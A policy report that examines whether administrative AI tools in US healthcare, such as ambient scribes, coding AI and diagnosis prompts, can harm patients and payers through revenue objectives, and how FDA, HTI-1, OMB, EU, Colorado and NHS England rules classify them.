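# Whether administrative AI tools can cause harm through their objectives

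## What are administrative AI tools, and how does a medical note become a payment?

Administrative AI tools are programs that vendors sell to hospitals, clinics and insurers for paperwork such as writing up visits, choosing billing codes, filing and judging claims, and booking appointments. Because they do not diagnose or treat anyone, many laws and hospital policies put them in the lowest risk class or do not cover them. But each tool has an objective, such as more revenue per visit or less money paid out per claim. The question is whether a tool can harm patients and payers by meeting that objective, even when nothing malfunctions.

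Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because American payment depends heavily on codes. To get paid, providers there must send insurers a claim with standardized codes for the patient's condition and the services delivered (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026, *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*). Diagnoses use the ICD-10-CM code set, and services use CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), which the American Medical Association maintains. The choice of code can change the payment for the same patient on the same day.

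### The kinds of tool

An ambient scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews. The software is called "ambient" because it runs in the background during the visit, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short overview from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

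After the scribe finishes the note, coding AI reads the record and proposes codes, usually for a human coder to accept or change, though GAO describes newer products that may assign codes on their own. General-purpose models do this poorly without specific training. Cook and colleagues, who work at the health-data company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, tested an open-weight model, Llama 3-70B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added codes. Its score for exact diagnosis codes rose from 0.18 to 0.70 after training on synthetic notes, and the trained model scored 0.74 for service codes. The test notes were also synthetic, so real charts may well be harder. Human coders' accuracy also varies, from about 50% to nearly 100% in the studies that Cook and colleagues cite, with a median near 80% in some settings.

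Hospitals also buy software that searches an inpatient's chart for secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay. If the chart shows repeated low sodium results but the notes contain no matching diagnosis, the software might send the physician a message asking whether the patient has hyponatremia. If the physician agrees and adds the diagnosis to the notes, the hospital can bill for it.

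In risk-adjustment chart review, a health plan or its contractor searches members' records for diagnoses that the original claims left out, because the government pays the plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses indicate worse health.

Insurers have their own tools for claims and for prior authorization, the approval a plan requires before it covers certain services. *Administrative AI* (2026) covers both. It reports on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held in January 2026 with health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies. For prior authorization, providers use AI to draft the medical justification, fill in the forms and write appeals, while insurers use it to sort requests and support the people deciding them. Each round costs the plan an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, so both have reason to automate. For claims, some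 insurers use algorithms to flag high visit levels that seem inconsistent with the note, then pay for a lower level, a practice called downcoding. The provider's and insurer's software can therefore work on the same code with opposite objectives.

### One visit, from conversation to claim

*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes ProFees, a coding system that Oracle built for its electronic health records. The paper includes an invented visit simple enough to follow from start to finish.

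Emily Carter, 24, is new to the practice. Her left ear has hurt since she went swimming the day before. She has no fever. She mentions that her eyes were itchy and red a few days ago, but antihistamine drops have helped. The physician finds a red, slightly swollen ear canal, diagnoses an outer-ear infection, and recommends over-the-counter acetic acid drops and a painkiller, but no antibiotics.

A scribe would turn that talk into a note with four parts: what the patient reports, what the examination found, the assessment, and the plan. The physician corrects and signs it. A coder, or coding AI, then picks a diagnosis code for the ear infection and a code for the level of the visit, and the practice sends both to the insurer in a claim. The insurer's software checks the claim, and the insurer pays it, denies it, or downcodes it, which means paying for a lower-level visit. If the patient owes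 a percentage of the bill, a higher visit level raises her share.

That level is a grade from one to five. Physicians may base it on time spent, but they usually base it on "medical decision making", which has three elements: the problems dealt with, the data reviewed, and the risk of what the physician decides to do. A visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three elements reach it. The table simplifies the American Medical Association's criteria as Nassar and colleagues reproduce them. Its prices are Medicare's 2026 national averages for returning patients, from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's price sheet *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2026).

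| Visit level | Problems, for example | Data, for example | Risk, for example | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (straightforward) | One minor problem | Little or none | Minimal | $59.45 |
| 3 (low) | One stable chronic illness, or one uncomplicated acute illness | Two tests or outside notes | Low | $95.19 |
| 4 (moderate) | Two stable chronic illnesses, or one that is getting worse | Three tests or outside notes | Managing a prescription drug | $135.61 |
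| 5 (high) | An illness that threatens life or bodily function | Two separate kinds of extensive data work | Deciding whether to hospitalize | $192.39 |

Emily has one uncomplicated acute illness, which rates as low complexity. The physician reviewed no tests, so the data element rates as straightforward. The risk is low. Two elements rated low make this a level 3 visit, which is code 99203 for a new patient. Medicare pays an average of $117.57 for that code and $177.36 for the next one up, 99204.

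Two small changes to the note could raise the visit to level 4. If the physician had prescribed drops instead of recommending an over-the-counter product, the risk element would be moderate, but the code would not change because one moderate element is not enough. If the note also recorded a fever, the problem element might become "acute illness with systemic symptoms", which is also moderate, and the visit would then be level 4. The claim would look the same whether Emily had the fever or the note recorded it by mistake.

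### How a language model picks the level

ProFees first has a language model (GPT-4o in the published tests) decide the type of visit from the note, the patient's age and whether she is new. The same model then rates the three elements. Its prompt for this step includes the three most similar visits, which ProFees looks up in a store of worked examples that Oracle's experts have checked.

Further prompts then tell the model to act as an auditor and check each rating against a list of common mistakes. The system runs the rating process three times and gives each element the rating that wins the vote. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, then apply the two-out-of-three test to choose the code, and the system attaches the model's written justification.

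Small instructions in such a system can affect payment. Oracle instructs the auditing model to judge problems mainly from the assessment and plan, and to use the patient's own account only as background, since patients may exaggerate. Emily's itchy eyes appear in her account but not in the plan, and counting them would not change her code. But if a patient mentioned a second stable chronic illness in passing, counting it would raise the problem element from low to moderate. A vendor could write the instruction to include or exclude such mentions.

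On 99 real visits that Oracle held back for testing, ProFees chose the exact code 36.85 percentage points more often than a commercial rule-based product and 4.73 points more often than the best single-prompt version of the same model. The paper reports these gains but not the accuracy itself. The store of worked examples also included the other test visits, annotated by the same expert whose codes counted as correct, so ProFees had more information about that expert's habits than it would have at a new hospital.

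When Oracle's expert recoded 117 development visits that a professional coder had already coded, the two disagreed on 65 of them, or 56%. They also disagreed on 45 of the 99 test visits. So for roughly half of these visits, the "right" code depends on which trained person is asked. A tool could lean towards the higher code in these cases without inventing anything, and its accuracy score might not reveal this, because exact-match scoring counts a code one level too high the same as one level too low.

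Nassar and colleagues chose exact matching because insurers judge claims code by code. They add that a nearly correct code does not change clinical care, since the visit code exists for billing. That is true of a code on a claim that nobody consults again, but there is dispute over whether the software that produces the code, and the note it is based on, can affect care.

### What the codes are worth

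Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, assigns each office visit code a number of relative value units. CodingIntel's *2026 conversion factor* breaks these down into the clinician's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice costs. To set the price of a visit, Medicare multiplies the total units by a conversion factor, which AAFP, the family physicians' academy, describes as the dollar amount Medicare pays per unit. For most physicians in 2026, that amount is about $33.40. A level 3 visit by a returning patient has 2.85 units and a level 4 visit has 4.06, so the level 4 price is $40.42, or 42%, higher.

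*New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the factor will drop to $32.63 on January 1, 2027. *Medicare Physician Payments* (KFF, 2026) explains that most of the 2.31% cut comes from the expiry of a one-year increase that Congress had funded. If the units stay the same, the two visits will pay about $93 and $132. A practice that billed only level 3 visits could make up the loss by moving one visit in eighteen to level 4. Software could easily cause a shift that small, and it would be hard to spot in any single chart.

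For hospital stays, Medicare starts from a national base rate and adjusts it for the patient's condition and local labor costs, among other things, according to CMS (2026), the agency that runs the program. The adjustment for the patient's condition is based on the stay's diagnosis-related group, or DRG, a category with a fixed weight. Many conditions have three DRGs: one without complications, one with a "complication or comorbidity", and one with a major complication or comorbidity. A single secondary diagnosis can move a stay from one DRG to another.

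Heart failure shows the size of the steps. The weights and lengths of stay below are federal figures for fiscal 2026, from a pricing file published by the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services. Each payment is the weight multiplied by the fiscal 2026 base operating rate of $6,752.61, from IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, a guide by the Illinois hospital association. The payments leave out local adjustments and a smaller separate payment for buildings and equipment.

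| Heart failure stay | Weight | Average days in hospital | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complicating diagnosis | 0.5660 | 2.5 | $3,822 |
| With a complication or comorbidity | 0.8490 | 3.7 | $5,733 |
| With a major complication or comorbidity | 1.2838 | 5.0 | $8,669 |

The weights are higher for patients with complications because they stay longer on average. But Medicare generally pays by category, so a hospital still receives the top amount for a patient with a documented major complication who goes home after two days. The base rate rose to $6,848.98 on October 1, 2026, based on the standardized amounts in HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a rule summary by an association of hospital finance staff. If the weights are unchanged, each step would now be slightly larger.

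In Medicare Advantage, private plans cover Medicare members, and the government pays each plan a monthly amount per member rather than a fee per service. Under a process called risk adjustment, it scales that amount by a risk score, which depends on age, sex, recorded diagnoses and other factors. For example, if the base payment is $1,000 a month and a member's score is 0.8, the plan receives $800 a month (these are round numbers; real ones vary by county, plan and diagnosis). If someone adds a diagnosis that raises the score by 0.3, the plan receives $1,100 a month, or $3,600 more over a year. The plan gets that money even if the member receives no treatment for the condition, so it can gain by searching old charts for diagnoses.

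### Higher codes, wrong codes and false claims

People often run four different things together when they argue about these tools.

Coding intensity is the number and severity of the codes a provider records for a given set of patients. It can rise while every code is correct. For example, a physician may have always managed a patient's diabetes and high blood pressure in the same visit, and renewed the prescriptions, but documented only the diabetes. When a scribe documents both, the visit's billing level rises from 3 to 4, though the physician billed honestly each time.

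Upcoding is billing above what the patient's condition or care supports. Billing Emily's sore ear as 99204 would be upcoding, by $59.79.

Undercoding is the reverse, as when the physician wrote up only the diabetes. Nassar and colleagues cite an estimate that providers undercoded nearly 9% of primary care visits in Florida, about 2.6 million a year, and lost roughly $114 million as a result. That is about $44 a visit, close to the gap between levels 3 and 4. They also cite a federal inspector general's estimate that in 2010 Medicare improperly paid $6.7 billion for visits of this kind, 21% of what it spent on them, and that 42% of claims carried the wrong code. Vendors therefore have a fair point that better coding would fix real errors. But some visits are overcoded and others undercoded, and a tool that fixes only the undercoding will raise revenue while making only correct changes.

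To violate the federal False Claims Act, a biller must submit a false claim knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the falsehood must matter to payment. A coder who picks 99204 for Emily by accident has upcoded but has not violated the Act. If a clinic's own auditors report that its software keeps adding fevers that patients did not have, and the managers continue billing for them, the clinic may be violating the Act.

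The distinction matters a great deal in court but much less to whoever pays the bill. PHTI warns that faster growth in coding intensity would raise health costs even if the coding is accurate.

### How widespread the tools are, and what GAO could establish

According to American Medical Association survey figures reported by GAO, the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. PHTI cites a survey of large health systems, all of which had adopted AI for clinical documentation. Both figures can be right because a health system can adopt an AI scribe long before most of its clinicians use it. Providers without these tools tend to be smaller, rural or independent, and GAO cites cost and the need for technical support as obstacles.

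GAO's July 2026 overview makes modest claims about the evidence, and GAO labels it technical insight for legislators, not an audit product. It says tools that suggest codes for human review are already widely used. It also cites one study in which scribes cut documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. PHTI puts the saving at about two hours per physician per year, which a physician saving two minutes per appointment would reach after 60 appointments. There is therefore no agreed estimate of even the best-known benefit.

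Accuracy is even less certain. One developer reported more than 95% coding accuracy at a five-hospital system and savings of over $1 million a year on coding in its emergency departments. Oracle's coders disagreed on codes, so it matters whose codes the developer used as the standard for the 95% figure. GAO found few independent studies and notes that some AI scribes keep neither the recording nor the transcript, which limits a hospital's ability to compare the note with what people said.

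GAO says the tools could raise costs if they capture more diagnoses and services than older methods did, but it calls the overall effect on spending uncertain. PHTI's workshop concluded that providers' AI is already increasing billing. GAO poses two questions for policymakers: what information they need to limit mistakes and unintended consequences, and how agencies and insurers can oversee the tools well enough to ensure proper payment. GAO mentions patient harm only once and attributes it to inaccuracy. It does not address what an accurate tool with a revenue objective might do to a patient.

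## Which rules treat administrative AI as low risk, and by what test?

Rules exempt administrative AI for different reasons, and the same product can be unregulated under one scheme and regulated as a medical device under another. Suppose a clinic buys an ambient scribe that records visits, drafts summary notes, and suggests diagnosis codes and a visit level. A clinician reviews every note and suggestion, and the vendor has tuned the suggestions to raise revenue per visit. Which rules would cover this scribe, and would the revenue target matter under any of them?

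### The American device exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate health software only if it counts as a "device", which usually means that its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016, the U.S. Congress removed several kinds of software from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act (*114th Congress Public Law 255*). The exclusion for software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility" is now in section 520(o)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section's examples include billing and claims information, appointment schedules, eligibility for health benefits, and the analysis of past claims to predict how much care people will use.

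The test is intended use. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, applies it through one question about whether the software function is for administrative support. If the developer answers yes, the result is "likely not a device". No question covers what the software maximizes or who else will use its output.

This exclusion puts administrative software below FDA's lowest risk tier. FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II and Class III, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and even makers of Class I devices have general duties such as reporting adverse events and following quality-management rules. Makers of excluded software have none of those duties. By June 2026 FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices but apparently none that uses generative AI, so the generative scribes now common in clinics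 are used without its authorization.

FDA noted in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it had never treated most of these administrative functions as devices, so Congress was mostly writing existing practice into law.

The scribe's code suggestions fit easily under "claims or billing information". Its notes are harder to place, because clinical notes are not among the administrative examples. Congress wrote a separate exclusion for electronic patient records, which applies only if health professionals create or review the records, the records are part of federally certified health software, and the maker does not intend the function to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe sold separately from the clinic's certified record system might fail the certification condition. That alone would not make it a device, because a device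 must also have a medical purpose.

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) write in *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief, that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes is probably outside FDA's reach, but if the same software suggests diagnoses or treatments, FDA could regulate those functions.

FDA must judge each function of a product separately. If our scribe also had a diagnostic feature, FDA could review that feature and consider how the billing feature affected it, but could not regulate the billing feature itself. FDA can consider a billing tool's influence on other software only where that software is a device in the same product.

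### Can FDA bring administrative software back under regulation?

Congress let FDA reverse some exclusions through a process lawyers call the "clawback". To do so, FDA must find that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must then publish its evidence and a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment, and issue a final order.

The clawback in section 520(o)(3) covers patient records, the transfer and display of test data, and some clinical decision support, but not administrative software. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017), a law firm's analysis written weeks after the Act passed, says so explicitly.

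A footnote in FDA's 2019 guidance describes the clawback as covering paragraphs (A) to (D) of the exclusion, including the administrative one, (A). But the statute applies the clawback only to (C), (D) and (E), and FDA's guidance is not binding. The statute would therefore support a vendor fighting an order against its billing software.

Under section 520(o)(4)(C), FDA may still regulate software that meets the criteria for Class III. That class covers devices for which lighter controls would not be enough and that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A code suggestion seems unlikely to meet that standard, and FDA would probably also have to show that the software had a medical purpose.

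Even where the clawback applies, the first factor FDA must consider is how likely and severe the harm would be if the software did "not perform as intended". The other factors are the software's role in clinical judgment, whether a professional can check the basis for its output, and who uses it and where. FDA could presumably also consider harm from software that works as designed, since the finding itself is about "use". But Congress clearly had malfunction in mind, and the scribe in our example is not malfunctioning when it raises revenue.

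### When a billing prompt reads like medical advice

Intended use is a workable test when a tool has one purpose. It works less well for hospital software that detects repeated low sodium results and sends the physician a message asking whether the patient has hyponatremia. The hospital may have bought the software to record billable diagnoses, but the message also suggests a diagnosis to the physician.

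FDA's guide for developers treats a similar function differently in laboratory systems, where software that analyzes data from a medical device and flags an out-of-range value remains a device. The hospital's software also works from abnormal results, but a vendor can describe the message as billing support. Congress did not say which description applies when both are true of the same message.

If FDA regarded the message as clinical decision support, the vendor could try to claim another exclusion. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work from medical information, support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

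On January 6, FDA issued revised guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency kept its overall approach but softened its position on software that offers a single recommendation. FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means FDA does not expect the maker to register the product or submit it for review.

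Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A message that names only hyponatremia might qualify, depending on what else could explain the results. So a billing tool can now do more diagnostic work before it needs FDA review.

### Federal rules on disclosure and government use

Another American rule, HTI-1, applies to software based on how it works, whatever its purpose. Issued in 2024 by the federal office that certifies electronic health records, it covers "predictive decision support interventions", meaning tools that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. On that wording, a suggested visit level could count because it helps someone decide what to bill, but a transcript probably would not.

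HTI-1 requires disclosure and risk management but doesn't set a risk tier. A certified record developer must give users information about each predictive tool it supplies, such as the tool's intended use, training data, and test results. A vendor could provide all of this without mentioning that it had tuned the tool's suggestions for revenue. If a clinic buys its AI scribe from a separate company, the record developer doesn't have to provide this information. In December 2025, the office that issued HTI-1 proposed HTI-5, which would remove the disclosure requirements.

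Federal agencies have their own test for the AI they use. It would apply to an AI scribe in a veterans' hospital but not in a private clinic. Memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and continue to monitor them.

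An AI scribe's draft note is seldom the principal basis for anything on the day the clinician signs it. A suggested billing code comes closer to meeting that test because it may determine the bill, but an agency could argue that the coder's judgment is the principal basis. That argument is plausible for a single billing claim but weaker if coders accept nearly every suggestion, so an agency would need to know how often they do.

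### Europe and Colorado: what kind of decision is it?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside body's assessment, or if its use appears in a list called Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, and systems for pricing life and health insurance or for emergency triage. It does not include systems for medical notes or for coding providers' bills.

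Some systems on the list can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
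- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples.

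The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and speech processing as an example of a preparatory one. The first fairly describes coding AI, and the second a scribe. Our scribe does not need the exemption, though, because its use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The scribe might need the exemption if a public insurer used its codes to decide who qualified for a service. The vendor would have to argue that a diagnosis code had no material influence on that decision, which could be difficult. The result of the European test can therefore change when the same output is used for a new purpose, but someone has to notice the new use and reassess the system.

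None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and to December 2, 2027, for other high-risk systems.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, before later delays, also based its test on the type of decision. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". This included decisions that significantly affect whether a consumer gets health care or insurance, or its cost or terms. Like the European Act, it left out AI that performs a narrow procedural task.

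Cost makes this wording unusually relevant to billing, since a higher visit level can raise the patient's share. A lawyer could argue that the software was a substantial factor in that cost. The vendor would reply that choosing a code is a narrow procedural task and that a person made the choice. The Act also exempted some AI recommendations from health providers where a clinician had to act on them, as long as they were not high-risk. (Some states separately restrict how insurers use algorithms to deny care.)

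### Britain: does the software summarize?

NHS England, which runs England's public health service, issued guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. Under that guidance, a product that only turns speech into text is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarize the conversation probably is. NHS England expects the second kind to have at least Class I status under the rules of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

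Class I is the lowest British class of medical device, and manufacturers mostly declare for themselves that they meet its requirements, so the burden is lighter than the word "device" may suggest. But NHS England also expects a clinical safety assessment from both the supplier and the organization that uses the scribe. Under American rules, the same summary can stay outside device law as long as the vendor does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

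Regulators have good reason to treat summaries differently, because a summary leaves things out and the next clinician may see only what remains. A person or the software has to decide whether a passing mention, like Emily's itchy eyes, belongs in the note, and the vendor can influence that decision. The British test covers software that makes the decision, but it does not require the vendor to state what the decision is meant to increase.

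### How researchers rate documentation work

Researchers who write their own risk tables tend to rate documentation as riskier than American device law does. In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) surveyed clinicians at an academic medical center in Tucson, Arizona, and then rated the risk of each task in the survey. They rated drafting patient notes and transcribing visits as high-risk, along with diagnostic assistance. They rated scheduling and "documentation cleanup or formatting" as low-risk.

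They reason that clinicians must independently check AI output for any task even tangentially related to patient care. Data entry gets a medium rating, with a warning to take particular care over data used in later decisions. This is the closest the table comes to judging a task by how its output is used. The table has no row for billing or coding.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and the survey does not test them. Only 44 of about 2,000 clinicians responded. Still, the table shows why rating a whole tool is difficult in practice. One AI scribe may transcribe a visit, draft the note and clean up its formatting in a few seconds, so its rating would depend heavily on whether a hospital judged it by its lowest-risk or highest-risk task.

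*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) assigns risk tiers by closeness to patient care. It covers language models that grade other models' output, which a hospital might use to check an AI scribe's notes. Research and teaching uses are low risk. Checking clinical documentation is moderate risk because it can affect patients indirectly, and a person must verify the output before any clinical use. Triage and medication alerts are high risk.

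For the moderate tier, Li and colleagues would require bias tests, specialist reviewers from more than one site, and quarterly recalibration. They also warn that a judge from the same model family as the system it checks may share its blind spots. But most of their requirements are about finding errors. If a scribe recorded every billable condition correctly and was less thorough about the rest, a judge that checked only for false statements would pass the notes.

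### One scribe under every scheme

The table classifies the clinic's scribe under each scheme, assuming that the scribe makes no treatment suggestions and that a person approves each note and code. Several of the classifications are arguable because regulators have not ruled on this exact product.

| Scheme | What the answer depends on | The summary note | The suggested codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. device law | Intended use of each function | Probably not a device | Not a device |
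| HTI-1 | Whether it predicts or recommends, and who supplies it | Probably not covered | Disclosure, if the record developer supplies it |
| OMB memo (federal agencies only) | Whether it is a principal basis for a significant decision | Probably not high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| EU AI Act | Listed use, or a product needing outside assessment | Not high-risk, unless it is such a product | Not high-risk |
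| Colorado's 2024 act | Whether it is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Probably not high-risk | Arguable, because cost counts |
| NHS England | Whether it summarizes | Probably a device, Class I or higher | No separate tier |
| Pungitore and Mosier | Researchers' rating of the task | High | No rating |
| Li and colleagues (for an AI that checks the scribe) | Closeness to patient care | Moderate | Not listed |

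Most rules that treat clinical notes and billing codes separately give the notes more scrutiny. But the revenue target applies to the codes, which depend on what the note contains. A clinic could have the note checked for safety and the codes checked for accuracy without anyone checking whether the note was being shaped to produce codes that bring in more revenue.

The table does not include the vendor's objective. None of the answers would change if the vendor retuned the scribe to favor the higher code, or the lower one, in every doubtful case.

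### The case for the exemptions

There are good reasons to exempt administrative AI from FDA review, including the burden on developers and the agency. Most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show FDA that they are substantially equivalent to something already on sale. According to Sandalow and colleagues, some developers find FDA's review routes slow and unclear, and some have abandoned promising tools because of the expense. FDA's staff also shrank by nearly 15% between 2023 and September 2025, and reviewing appointment software would leave them less time to review software that detects tumors.

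Device review might not even catch a bias towards higher billing codes. FDA examines whether a product is safe and effective for its stated use. For coding AI, that would probably mean measuring accuracy, which can miss such a bias. Someone worried about billing objectives could reasonably conclude that FDA is the wrong agency to deal with them.

Supporters can also cite FDA's reports on the excluded software, which Congress requires every two years. The *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks. For administrative software, the agency had received one adverse event report in two years. A radiology system had failed to send an exam to the scheduling queue, and nobody reported harm to a patient.

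This evidence is weaker than it sounds. FDA acknowledges that nobody has to report adverse events from excluded software, so it may be missing some. The event reported to it was a malfunction, which a user can see and describe, but a physician who orders a test partly because of a billing prompt is unlikely to think of that as a software incident. The benefits and risks that FDA lists for administrative software concern matters such as interpreters, drug inventories and appointment reminders. One study covers the accuracy of diagnosis codes, but none covers software built to raise revenue. FDA asked for new evidence in July 2026 for its next report, according to its *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (2026).

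Human review is a better argument for treating these tools as low risk. A clinician signs the AI scribe's note, and a coder can reject suggested codes. If the scribe invents a fever, the person who examined the patient is well placed to notice. Reviewers are much less likely to notice a pattern spread over thousands of charts. If the software prompts only for diagnoses that raise payment, a careful reviewer may rightly accept every prompt but will not see prompts for other diagnoses.

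Finally, laws such as the False Claims Act already govern billing, and insurers have a strong financial reason to challenge codes that look too high. These checks address money directly, which device regulation does not. But when a code is correct, an insurer's auditor has little reason to ask whether the prompt behind it also changed the patient's treatment. The exemptions are therefore easiest to defend when a billing tool's output affects only the bill.

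## How can a billing objective spread beyond billing?

A billing tool affects more than the bill when clinicians, insurers or other software act on what it writes. Whether the tool's objective spreads along with its output depends partly on which objective is meant. It could be the hospital's reason for buying the tool, the metric the vendor uses to tune and sell it, or the behavior the model learned in training, and these can all differ.

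### The buyer's goal, the vendor's metric and the model's behavior

Buyers want ambient scribes to reduce documentation time, make room for more visits, and increase revenue per visit, according to PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). The clinicians whose comments appear in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* often doubted that scribes let them see more patients, but many valued the complete notes, help with coding, and wording that payers require.

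Vendors first pitched scribes as a way to save doctors time, and now also explicitly promote them as a way to increase revenue, according to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026). In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) suggest that competition is one reason. Doximity, an online network for doctors, gives its scribe away, so other vendors can no longer charge much for transcription alone. They have to compete on what happens after the transcript, including how well the note supports higher codes. The brief quotes a funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare said that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

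The model's own behavior is the hardest of the three to observe. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes one way to train a note-writing model, by rewarding notes that are complete and grounded in fact. The reward does not include revenue. Complete notes do tend to bring in more revenue, since a coder can bill only for what the note records, but a model trained this way should record conditions just as carefully when they add no revenue.

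A vendor can also add a revenue objective without retraining the model, by writing an instruction, choosing which diagnoses trigger a message, or setting how confident the software must be before it suggests a code. So a hospital that only wants to reduce burnout may still get a scribe tuned for revenue. A vendor may also advertise higher revenue when its model has learned only to write thorough notes.

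### How revenue enters the product

The best-documented vendor claims concern Suki, an ambient scribe. KLAS Research, a firm that rates health software, studied pilots at three American health systems. The figures below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains from Suki AI*.

| Health system | Monthly gain per clinician | Change in visit levels, returning patients | Patient volume |
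|---|---|---|---|
| FMOL Health | $862 | Level 4 up 6.5% | Up 22% |
| McLeod Health | $1,004 in the pilot, $2,629 since | Level 3 down 18.2%, level 4 up 7.3%, level 5 up 5% | Up 18% |
| Rush | $178 | No figure given | No figure given |

The reported average gain of $1,223 a month depends on McLeod's later figure of $2,629; with the pilot figure of $1,004, the average would be $681. It is also unclear how much of the money came from coding. Suki's *When AI Actually Pays Off* (2026) credits McLeod's $1,004 to higher visit levels, but Bryon Frost, McLeod's chief medical information officer, told Fierce Healthcare that it also reflected the extra patients. Frost said that McLeod's main goal was to reduce burnout.

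Suki writes that its AI "doesn't upcode" and that better notes reflect what happened at the visit. It also discloses that it asked KLAS to include visit coding, patient volume and patient satisfaction among the measures. In a separate press release, Suki advertises $1,688 in extra monthly revenue per user. Suki therefore uses revenue to sell the product, whether or not its model has learned to increase it.

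Dai and colleagues cite a report from the vendor Abridge that physicians' work units rose 11% and risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit rose 14% at Riverside Health in Virginia. They caution that such increases are not necessarily upcoding.

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, raised this concern in a JAMA Health Forum article in January 2026. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash says that many vendors claim to enable higher-intensity billing, and that some advertise that they can maximize the number and severity of recorded diagnoses. She says a scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, and she expects some organizations to press clinicians for more visits to recover that cost. At Medicare's 2026 prices, a clinician could also cover the subscription by billing eight to thirteen visits a month at level 4 instead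 of level 3.

In the passage that Fierce Healthcare quotes, Nong and Neprash also note that a scribe may flag gaps in care, such as an overdue mammogram or colonoscopy, and that the screening brings in more revenue if the same organization provides it. The scribe can therefore raise revenue by suggesting care.

How a provider earns its money also affects what it wants from these tools. In *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026), Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, says that many health systems paid for each service are using technology to raise revenue. Accountable care organizations, whose pay depends partly on holding down total costs, have been slower to adopt it. Pearson finds this somewhat puzzling, but thinks they lack convincing evidence that the tools improve outcomes and cut costs. If she is right, buyers ask for clinical evidence mainly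 when the added revenue alone would not cover the tool's cost.

### What counts as objective propagation

Objective propagation is the spread of a tool's objective, through its outputs, into decisions that nobody meant the tool to make.

The hospital software that detects low sodium results sends the physician a message asking about hyponatremia. The vendor might rank its messages by how much each diagnosis would add to the payment. If the physician reads this message, starts thinking about sodium, and orders another blood test, the payment ranking has influenced who gets a test. If the vendor had ranked messages by danger to the patient, the physician might have read about a different problem first.

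The example suggests testing for propagation by changing the objective, keeping the patients the same, and checking whether anything other than the bill changes. The test also distinguishes propagation from three more familiar problems.

An AI scribe that records "no fever" as "fever" has made an ordinary error. Such errors should lower the bill about as often as they raise it, and fixing them should make the notes more accurate. A billing objective that spreads into the notes skews them towards whatever the tool is rewarded for, and it can do this through statements that are all true, as the one about low sodium was.

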